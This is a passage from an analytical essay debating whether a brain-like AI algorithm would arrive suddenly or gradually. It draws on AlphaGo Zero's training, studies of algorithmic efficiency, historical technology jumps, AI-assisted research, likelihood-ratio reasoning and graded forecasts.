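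The analogy with deep learning, however, doesn't support those four quiet years. Between 2012 and 2019, neural networks took over image recognition, speech recognition and translation, and companies made money from all three. Byrnes can answer that LLMs would overshadow an immature brain-like system. But his 2021 estimate runs until training systems are "widely-used", and an algorithm could hardly get its own software libraries and specialised chips without people noticing.

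He also makes the wait look short by measuring from AlexNet to GPT-2. AlexNet came 26 years after the 1986 paper, and GPT-2 was a long way from transformative AI. Starting at AlexNet is reasonable if people already have the computers and data the new algorithm needs, but stopping at GPT-2 is harder to defend because seven more years of work on neural networks have followed.

Greenblatt objected that LLMs also have a simple core, yet took years to develop. Byrnes asked him what people now do differently, after those years of algorithmic progress, to get the same result with less computation. Greenblatt replied that much of the answer is secret and that nobody understands the improvements since GPT-3 very well.

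### Twenty-five hours of Go

A single training run can make progress look much faster than the research behind it. To estimate how quickly a program can pass through the human range, Greenblatt looked at the learning curve of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program. By his reading, it had an Elo rating of about 2,400 after 15 hours, which would make it roughly the thousandth-best human player. After 40 hours, with less than three times as much computation, it had reached about 4,000, somewhat better than the best human. A player rated 1,600 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in 10,000.

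The results of Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, fit this reading. AlphaGo Zero played like a beginner at hour 3, greedily capturing stones, but after 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol. They rated AlphaGo Lee at 3,739, so a rating near 4,000 for AlphaGo Zero at hour 40 is believable, although the 3,739 comes from a separate tournament with more thinking time per move. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* gives 3,661 for Ke Jie, the top human player at the time.

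The 25 hours leave out most of the effort. Greenblatt points out that times within one run can mislead, partly because developers shrink the weight adjustments during training and partly because the best network size depends on the level of play. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days and reached a rating of 5,185, seems to have used more computation to reach the same ratings. The three-day run also began with settings that Silver and colleagues had tuned on a network from a preliminary run.

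The people who designed AlphaGo Zero had already spent years learning what works in Go. Crazy Stone, one of the stronger older programs, had a rating of about 1,900 (DeepMind, 2017). AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in October 2015, had a rating of 3,144. AlphaGo Lee followed in March 2016, and AlphaGo Master reached 4,858 by January 2017 with the help of human games. Each version of AlphaGo played better than the one before, although AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee ran on far more hardware than AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

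Two design changes account for much of the gain over AlphaGo Lee. When Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same games, a newer type of network, invented by image-recognition researchers, added more than 600 points. Using a single network to choose moves and judge positions, instead of a separate one for each, added about 600 more. Neither change involved a new theory of learning, and together they equaled three quarters of the difference between 2,400 and 4,000.

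Byrnes may therefore be right that one run could take a brain-like system from impressive to superhuman within a week. That run would come at the end of the maturation time, and we can infer little from its speed about how long the earlier work takes.

### A few large ideas or many small ones?

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made pretraining language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or nearly threefold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which ideas were responsible. They replaced components of a small modern transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance.

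Most components made little difference, each giving less than a twofold gain. The improvements also overlapped. Together, the changes gave a 7.9-fold improvement, while multiplying their separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. Both figures include the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an earlier type of network that reads text one token at a time. Even with generous allowances for ideas they hadn't tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold gain at this scale.

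They found the rest by training networks of different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation, from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the trend gives 77-fold at the scale of 2017's models. The table shows their estimates for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023. Each share is measured in logarithms.

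| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

On this evidence, one idea can contribute most of a decade's progress, as the compact-algorithm account would predict. By contrast, when the stick was broken at random into 20 pieces, the longest piece averaged only 18% of its length.

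These numbers are uncertain, though. The largest networks in the experiments had fewer than 30 million weights, so reaching 2023's scale means extending the trend by roughly five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% alters the totals considerably, but the two largest improvements still account for most of the gain. Epoch AI's figure of 22,000 is also 6.5 times the 3,360. Better training data, which the experiments didn't test, could explain the difference. The study stops in 2023, and Epoch AI has since estimated that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, although these models cost more to run.

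The 352-fold gain also came in stages. The baseline was a plain LSTM, but by 2017 the best translation programs had already added attention, the transformer's main ingredient, to their LSTMs. Compared with those programs, the transformer's saving would have been closer to the sixfold figure in the original paper. The rest of the advantage emerged as companies built larger models. Algorithmic progress of nearly threefold a year would produce a sixfold saving in less than two years and a 77-fold one in about four.

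If a new algorithm's advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did, a small group testing it on a few chips may see only a modest improvement, or even a loss, and give up. A company with a large cluster would be more likely to see what the algorithm could do. In 2017 nobody had enough chips to get the full benefit of the transformer, so the gain was spread over years. Today's clusters could reveal most of a similar gain within weeks, so the same kind of idea would look much more sudden.

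The study also makes it harder to measure a jump in years of earlier progress, because the yearly rate depends on the baseline. Suppose a company builds ever larger transformers and adds the same improvement to each, always halving the computation needed. Its models show no yearly progress compared with ordinary transformers of the same size, but Gundlach and colleagues find that they improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, only because they keep getting bigger. A forecaster using the LSTM comparison could expect rapid "algorithmic progress" even if nobody had another idea.

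### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for sudden jumps in technological trends, such as the height of the tallest buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each trend, the researchers calculated the past rate of progress and compared every new record with the level expected at that rate. For example, if a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two a year, but reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which counts as a 95-year jump.

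| Size of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 |
| A century or more | 39 | 15 |
| A century or more, and clearly off the earlier trend | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row, since one event can break several records. (The summary in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts 37 trends instead of 38.) On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of such a jump. Even that rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends in which they expected to find jumps.

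The rate may also be too low for AGI because AI Impacts counted only discontinuities of at least ten years, and one of three or four years would matter a great deal in AI. In the ImageNet contest, the best program's top five guesses missed the right label 28.2% of the time in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet cut this to 16.4% in 2012. At the earlier pace, that 9.4-point improvement would have taken nearly four years, so AlexNet was about three years early. AI Impacts correctly classifies it as less than a ten-year jump, though a trend drawn from two contests is weak evidence for either conclusion.

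Many of the jumps had little to do with insight. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, mostly because the trend had been nearly flat since the pyramids and someone paid for a much taller structure. Nuclear weapons fit Byrnes's argument better. They were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram of explosive, and the first test came six and a half years after physicists discovered fission in December 1938, following an enormous engineering project. Long and expensive development can thus end in a huge jump if the unfinished product is useless, as a partly built bomb was to an army.

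Software has improved more smoothly. Between 1984 and 2018, chess programs never gained ten years' worth of progress at once. Grace earlier compared algorithms with hardware in fields including chess, Go and physics simulation, and found that gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes her conclusion that improvements "tend to be incremental". She thought her figures might overstate typical progress, because people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast.

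### Do AI agents shorten the wait?

All of these histories come from a time when people wrote the code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects recent evidence of how much AI now speeds up AI research. Cunningham works at METR, which measures AI capabilities.

| Measurement | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up reported by Anthropic's engineers | About 4-fold | Self-reported opinion |
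| Productivity gain in METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4 to 2-fold | Self-reported opinion |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8-fold increase | Company's own count |
| Share of OpenAI's research computation spent on internal coding agents, over six months | 100-fold increase | Company's own count |
| How often Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers | 64% | Company's own test |

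The figures all point the same way, but none measures how much sooner a finished system arrives. Agents can write a lot of code that nobody needs, and OpenAI's 100-fold growth started from an unknown base. Programmers' own estimates are also unreliable. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their effect.

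Cunningham and colleagues also calculated what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In the past, multiplying training computation by 2.7 has added about 6.5 points, and algorithms have improved about as fast as research effort has grown. If better algorithms raise the score in the same way as more computation, each extra point has to make research about 15% (1/6.5) more productive for progress to keep accelerating. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the fourfold speed-up were real and applied to all research, each point would have made research only 9% (4^(1/16) − 1) more productive. That 9% is an average, though, and recent points have probably helped more than earlier ones.

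Agents could help a new algorithm mature faster without reaching that threshold. Suppose that half of Byrnes's three to six years is engineering and the rest is waiting for experiments. Making the engineering four times faster would cut the total to about two to four years. If engineering is nine tenths of the time, the total would fall to about one to two years.

Experiments already use most of the computation in AI research. Epoch AI estimated that only a tenth of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into final training runs. How much the supply of computation limits research depends on the algorithm. If Byrnes is right that a complete training run takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, a company with 100,000 H100s could do a thousand of them in parallel in under three days. But if each run takes as much computation as Grok 4's did, programmers who work faster would still spend most of their time waiting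 for experiments to finish.

Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and least with designing new kinds of network. Much of the work Byrnes listed for the years after 2012, such as software libraries and code for new chips, is easy to check. But gains from such work can run out. If two steps each use half the computation and agents can improve only one, they can at most double overall efficiency.

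They also doubt that agents are as good at major breakthroughs, such as finding ways to learn efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings. Still, they think an agent trying only to raise a test score might stumble on a highly sample-efficient algorithm that keeps learning while people use it. The agent would then have supplied the insight as well as the engineering.

If agents shorten maturation, they will also make gradual progress harder to tell from a jump. Twenty innovations that take four months each, one after another, would take more than six years. At one month each, they would take less than two years, and a government that needs a year to write a regulation would have little time to respond to any of them.

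## Which observations would tell the two accounts apart?

Most of the evidence about the brain's efficiency fits both accounts to some degree, so we need to compare how well it fits each. The likelihood ratio does this by dividing the probability of an observation if the first account is true by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the starting odds of the first account against the second by this ratio gives the updated odds.

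Suppose you think the two accounts are equally likely, and you then see something that is four times as likely on the compact-algorithm account as on the costly-prior account. The odds become 4 to 1 in favor of the compact-algorithm account, so its probability rises from 50% to 80%. If you had started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, you would end at 50%.

Failures are also evidence, but often weaker evidence than successes. Suppose the chance that somebody builds a small, general, fast learner by 2035 is 40% if the compact-algorithm account is true and 10% if the costly-prior account is true. If somebody built one, the odds in favor of the compact-algorithm account would rise by a factor of four. If nobody did, those odds would be multiplied by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, which would lower the probability of that account only from 50% to 40%.

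Multiplying ratios together can overstate the evidence when the observations are related. Three observations with a ratio of four each would turn even odds into 64 to 1, or 98%, but only if none of them makes the others more likely. Suppose three laboratories report small networks that solve puzzles from a few examples, and all three made altered copies of the puzzles in the same way. The first result would then lead you to expect the other two on either account. If those two have a ratio of only 1.1 each, the final probability is 83%.

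Some striking facts do little to distinguish the two accounts because both predict them, which makes the likelihood ratio close to one. For example, both accounts are meant to explain why children need far fewer words than LLMs to learn language.

The ratio also compares only two accounts, and a mixture may be closer to the truth. Suppose you give each pure account a probability of 40%, and give 20% to a mixture in which a short algorithm relies on inherited drives. You then observe something that had a 40% chance of occurring under the compact-algorithm account, 10% under the costly-prior account and 80% under the mixture. The observation favors the compact-algorithm account over the costly-prior account by four to one, but it raises the compact-algorithm account's probability only from 40% to 44%, while the mixture's rises from 20% to 44%.

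### Seven possible tests

Why the brain is efficient is a separate question from whether efficient AGI would arrive suddenly. The brain could depend on thousands of inherited details while engineers find a different, short algorithm by chance. Or the brain's algorithm could be short, but engineers might rebuild it in many useful stages. The last column of the table shows which question each test helps answer.

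| Observation | If the compact-algorithm account is true | If the costly-prior account is true | Likely confound | Can anyone check it now? | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small system, trained from scratch, quickly learns unrelated skills | Likely once somebody finds the algorithm | Unlikely without a huge search for the design | Priors hidden in the data or the set-up | Only on small tasks | Both |
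| Researchers remove parts one at a time | Learning collapses without one part | Each loss does a little harm | Parts adapted to each other | In AI systems, but hardly in brains | Both |
| Algorithm searches get more and more computation | Little for a long time, then a large gain | Steady gains | Scores that reward only early progress | Yes | Suddenness only |
| Pretrained networks compete with untrained ones as data grows | The head start fades | The saving persists, even on unrelated skills | Pretraining data that resembles the new task | Yes | Brain only |
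| Simulations built from measured circuits try to learn | Simplified wiring works about as well | Only the measured details work well | Adult wiring includes what the animal learned | The wiring, but not yet the learning | Brain only |
| People play games with familiar objects disguised | They still learn much faster than programs | They lose most of their advantage | Adults have learned what the objects do | Yes | Brain only |
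| Developers score each version of a new kind of AI | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | Tests too hard to register early gains | Only if developers publish the scores | Suddenness only |

### Tests on machines

The most informative result would be a small system that starts from random weights and quickly learns skills with little in common, such as steering an unfamiliar robot and picking up the grammar of an invented language. Small systems have so far done well only in narrow fields, with help from priors their designers supplied. Outsiders could rule out such help by choosing the skills after the developers have frozen the design. The developers should also publish a log of every design they tried, because even a short program may have taken a long search to find. A success under these conditions would still be stronger evidence about what engineers can build than about the brain,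 which might work differently.

Whether a system learns the parts of a task together or in stages may also help tell the two accounts apart. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) compares ordinary neural networks, which can learn many kinds of task but need a lot of data, with networks that a long outer search had prepared for one kind of task. The prepared networks needed little data, but only on that kind of task. They learned nearly all the parts of a task together, while ordinary networks learned them one after another. If a new system learned everything at once on some kinds of task and in stages on others, I would suspect that it had a hidden prior for the kinds it learned all at once.

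A system can also look like a better learner because it chooses its own data. Finding the melting point of a wax to within a tenth of a degree, in a range of 100 degrees, takes about ten tests if each one halves the remaining range, but a thousand or more if you pick temperatures at random. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says such choices could in theory explain the entire gap between children and LLMs, but calls this doubtful because what children choose to explore doesn't look especially informative. Researchers could check by giving an ordinary network the data that a fast learner chose for itself.

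Removal tests are easy to run on software. Researchers remove one part, retrain the rest and measure how much more data or computation the system needs. But as with the steam engine, a finished system may depend on a part that earlier versions managed without. Two parts might also do nothing separately but together make a system 100 times more efficient. Removing either one would eliminate the whole gain, so each would appear to be solely responsible for it.

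To find out how gradual the path could have been, researchers have to add the parts in different orders. Twenty parts can be combined in about a million ways. If each combination takes 10²⁰ FLOP to test, testing them all takes 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. A jump was unavoidable if every order includes a large step. Otherwise, engineers could have arrived gradually, though they might not have found an order that allowed it.

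Researchers should measure how the best result of an algorithm search changes as the computation grows. Suppose a company runs searches with 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. If each tenfold increase makes the best design another 40% more efficient, the next increase will probably help by a similar amount. If the first three searches find nothing and the last finds a thirtyfold gain, a sudden jump becomes more plausible. Published searches have mostly made steady progress, but they could only find designs whose intermediate versions scored well. A fairer test would keep some low-scoring designs for longer. It would also use the same LLM to suggest changes in every search, to separate the effect of more computation from that of better LLMs.

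Pretraining can give a network a head start, a better way of learning, or both. OpenAI researchers measured the benefit in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021). They pretrained networks on English text, trained them further on Python programs, and calculated how much extra Python an untrained network would need to do as well. Their formula was

extra data = *k* × *D*^0.18 × *N*^0.38

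where *D* is the amount of Python the pretrained network saw, *N* is its number of weights and *k* is a constant. If *D* grows tenfold, the extra data grows only 1.5-fold. So if pretraining was at first worth nine times the Python available, it is worth only 1.4 times as much after a tenfold increase, and a fifth as much after a hundredfold one.

The formula fits only when data for the new task is scarce, and larger networks benefit more. A fading advantage is evidence against the costly-prior account, which requires an inherited start to still reduce the data a teenager needs to learn chemistry. The evidence is slight because training on English text is a poor imitation of evolution.

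### Tests on brains and people

Neuroscientists can now simulate some measured circuits. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a computer model of a fruit fly's brain with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons help start feeding. But the model's connections had fixed strengths, so it couldn't learn. In 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with roughly 500 million connections. A wiring diagram records connections at a single moment, so it doesn't show the rule by which they change.

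If somebody adds a plausible learning rule, a useful test would compare three versions of the circuit: the measured one, one with the connections shuffled within each cell type, and a simple pattern repeated many times. If all three learn equally well, the fine wiring matters little. If the measured one learns much faster, researchers will still have to work out whether the advantage came from the mouse's genes or its experience.

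Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe seizures, and many of these children can still walk and talk. This fits a uniform cortex, but it is hard to interpret as a removal test because the surgery takes away many copies of a circuit and leaves the remaining copies with all their components.

In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much prior knowledge helps people play a simple video game with ladders, enemies and a key. People finished the normal version in about two minutes, but took more than twenty when the researchers disguised the objects so that players couldn't use what they knew about them. Prior knowledge therefore explains much of how quickly people learn such games. But people learn about ladders after birth, so tests with small children would give better evidence of what people inherit.

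In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues wrote general expectations about objects, physics, other agents and goals into a program, which learned a set of 90 games about as quickly as people did. That suggests the useful priors can be general enough to write by hand, at least for video games. The program received each game as a description of its objects, so it didn't have to identify them from images.

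### Warning signs

Before a sudden jump, these would be signs to look for:

- A method solves toy problems or has a few niche uses, while most researchers ignore it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes compares this stage to probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that reason about uncertainty, which has enthusiasts and beats a few benchmarks.
- One change makes a small system better at many unrelated tasks.
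- The new method's advantage over existing ones grows as the system gets bigger.
- Somebody turns a theory of the cortex into a program that does something useful.

A gradual arrival should look more like this:

- Companies sell early versions that are expensive to run, or add parts of the new method to LLMs.
- The data needed to reach a fixed test score falls by a similar factor each year.
- Separate groups reach similar efficiency with different ingredients.
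- AI companies spend a growing share of their computation on searching for algorithms.
- The world economy starts growing much faster, as Christiano expects. Byrnes expects nothing of the kind before superintelligence.

Outsiders could miss several of these observations because companies needn't publish how much computation they spend on algorithm search, how much data their latest models needed or how well a new method scales. Byrnes thinks governments would gain only a little from knowing where all the giant data centres are and what code they run, since he expects the decisive work to need about ten chips.

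Early signs of a jump are also easy to dismiss as toys. Many toy methods do fail, so a government that reacted to each one would raise constant false alarms. Byrnes adds that researchers trying to replace LLMs often advertise their work as making AI more controllable or robust, so regulators may take it for safety research.

Even a careful test could give false reassurance. An AI that goes on learning might fail a task during testing and learn to do it later. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that a network could also perform poorly until near the end of training and then generalise as people do. Developers who stop unpromising runs early would never see the improvement. This idea, which Gwern had summarised by April 2024, remains a proposal.

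### Predictions on record

One prediction of a near-term breakthrough has clearly failed. In July 2025, a forum user called testingthewaters wrote in *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* that research into human-like continual learning was close to maturity. The user predicted that within six months this research would produce a small model about as good as GPT-4 that kept updating its own weights. Jessica Taylor marked the prediction false in *2025 in AI predictions*, published in January 2026, about when the six months ran out.

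The failure is very weak evidence against the compact-algorithm account, because that account doesn't imply that anyone would succeed so soon. If the chance of success was 3% on that account and 1% on the costly-prior account, the failure would lower the probability of the compact-algorithm account from 50% to 49.5%.

Taylor also graded Jack Gallagher's October 2024 bet that within a year most people would have stopped using Adam, the family of learning rules that includes AdamW. She called it partially correct, because a newer method, Muon, had become popular and Moonshot AI had used it to train Kimi K2. Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW. At a threefold improvement a year, that equals seven to eight months of progress, which is the kind of step that people who predict a gradual arrival expect.

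LLMs have improved at least as fast as two forecasts in Taylor's list predicted, but both accounts of the brain allow for that, so their pace does not tell the two accounts apart. Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on AlphaGo Zero, predicted that models would work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, so Schrittwieser was right only if a 50% success rate counts. Ryan Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over roughly two years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, though a later correction lowered the scores of recent models.

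Most of the other relevant predictions on the list, all from 2025, are still open.

| Forecaster | Prediction | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Steven Byrnes | The next kind of AI arrives in "probably 5 to 25 years" | 2030–2050 |
| Ilya Sutskever | AI learns as well as a human in 5 to 20 years | 2030–2045 |
| Andrej Karpathy | AGI takes about a decade | About 2035 |
| Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning | LLMs won't represent the leading edge for more than a decade | About 2035 |
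| Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research | No new trends by 2035 beyond transformers, pretraining, reasoning and handling more kinds of data | 2035 |

Sutton's and McGrew's forecasts can hardly both be right, but neither covers how sudden a change would be. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, addresses that in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He estimates when the next big idea will arrive using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If *T* years have passed since the last such idea, the chance of waiting more than another *x* years is *T*/(*T* + *x*), so there is a 25% chance that the next one arrives within *T*/3 years. That means a 25% chance of an idea as important as the transformer, from 2017, within three years, and the same chance of one as important as modern deep learning, which he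 dates to 2010, within about five.

Alexander expects companies to adopt a new approach only when LLMs stop improving, and he expects progress to then continue from the same level at the same rate. He also points out that companies could give the new approach a brain-sized amount of computation almost at once, because the clusters already exist. That makes me doubt that the rate would stay the same. I see no obvious reason why progress would follow the old trend if a new method used those chips a hundred times more efficiently.

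Byrnes's prediction about LLMs is the hardest to grade. He titled an earlier essay *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* but has since dropped the word "plateau", and his current view that LLMs will always lack something could be true even if they set records on every benchmark. His test with an invented programming language would be easier to grade, and somebody could run it within a year or so.

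Nobody can check the forecast of a jump within two years, probably before any deployment, until the new kind of AI appears. Greenblatt will have been right about the order if a system running the new kind of algorithm on a giant cluster automates large parts of AI research before the jump. An LLM that did the same research wouldn't settle the disagreement.
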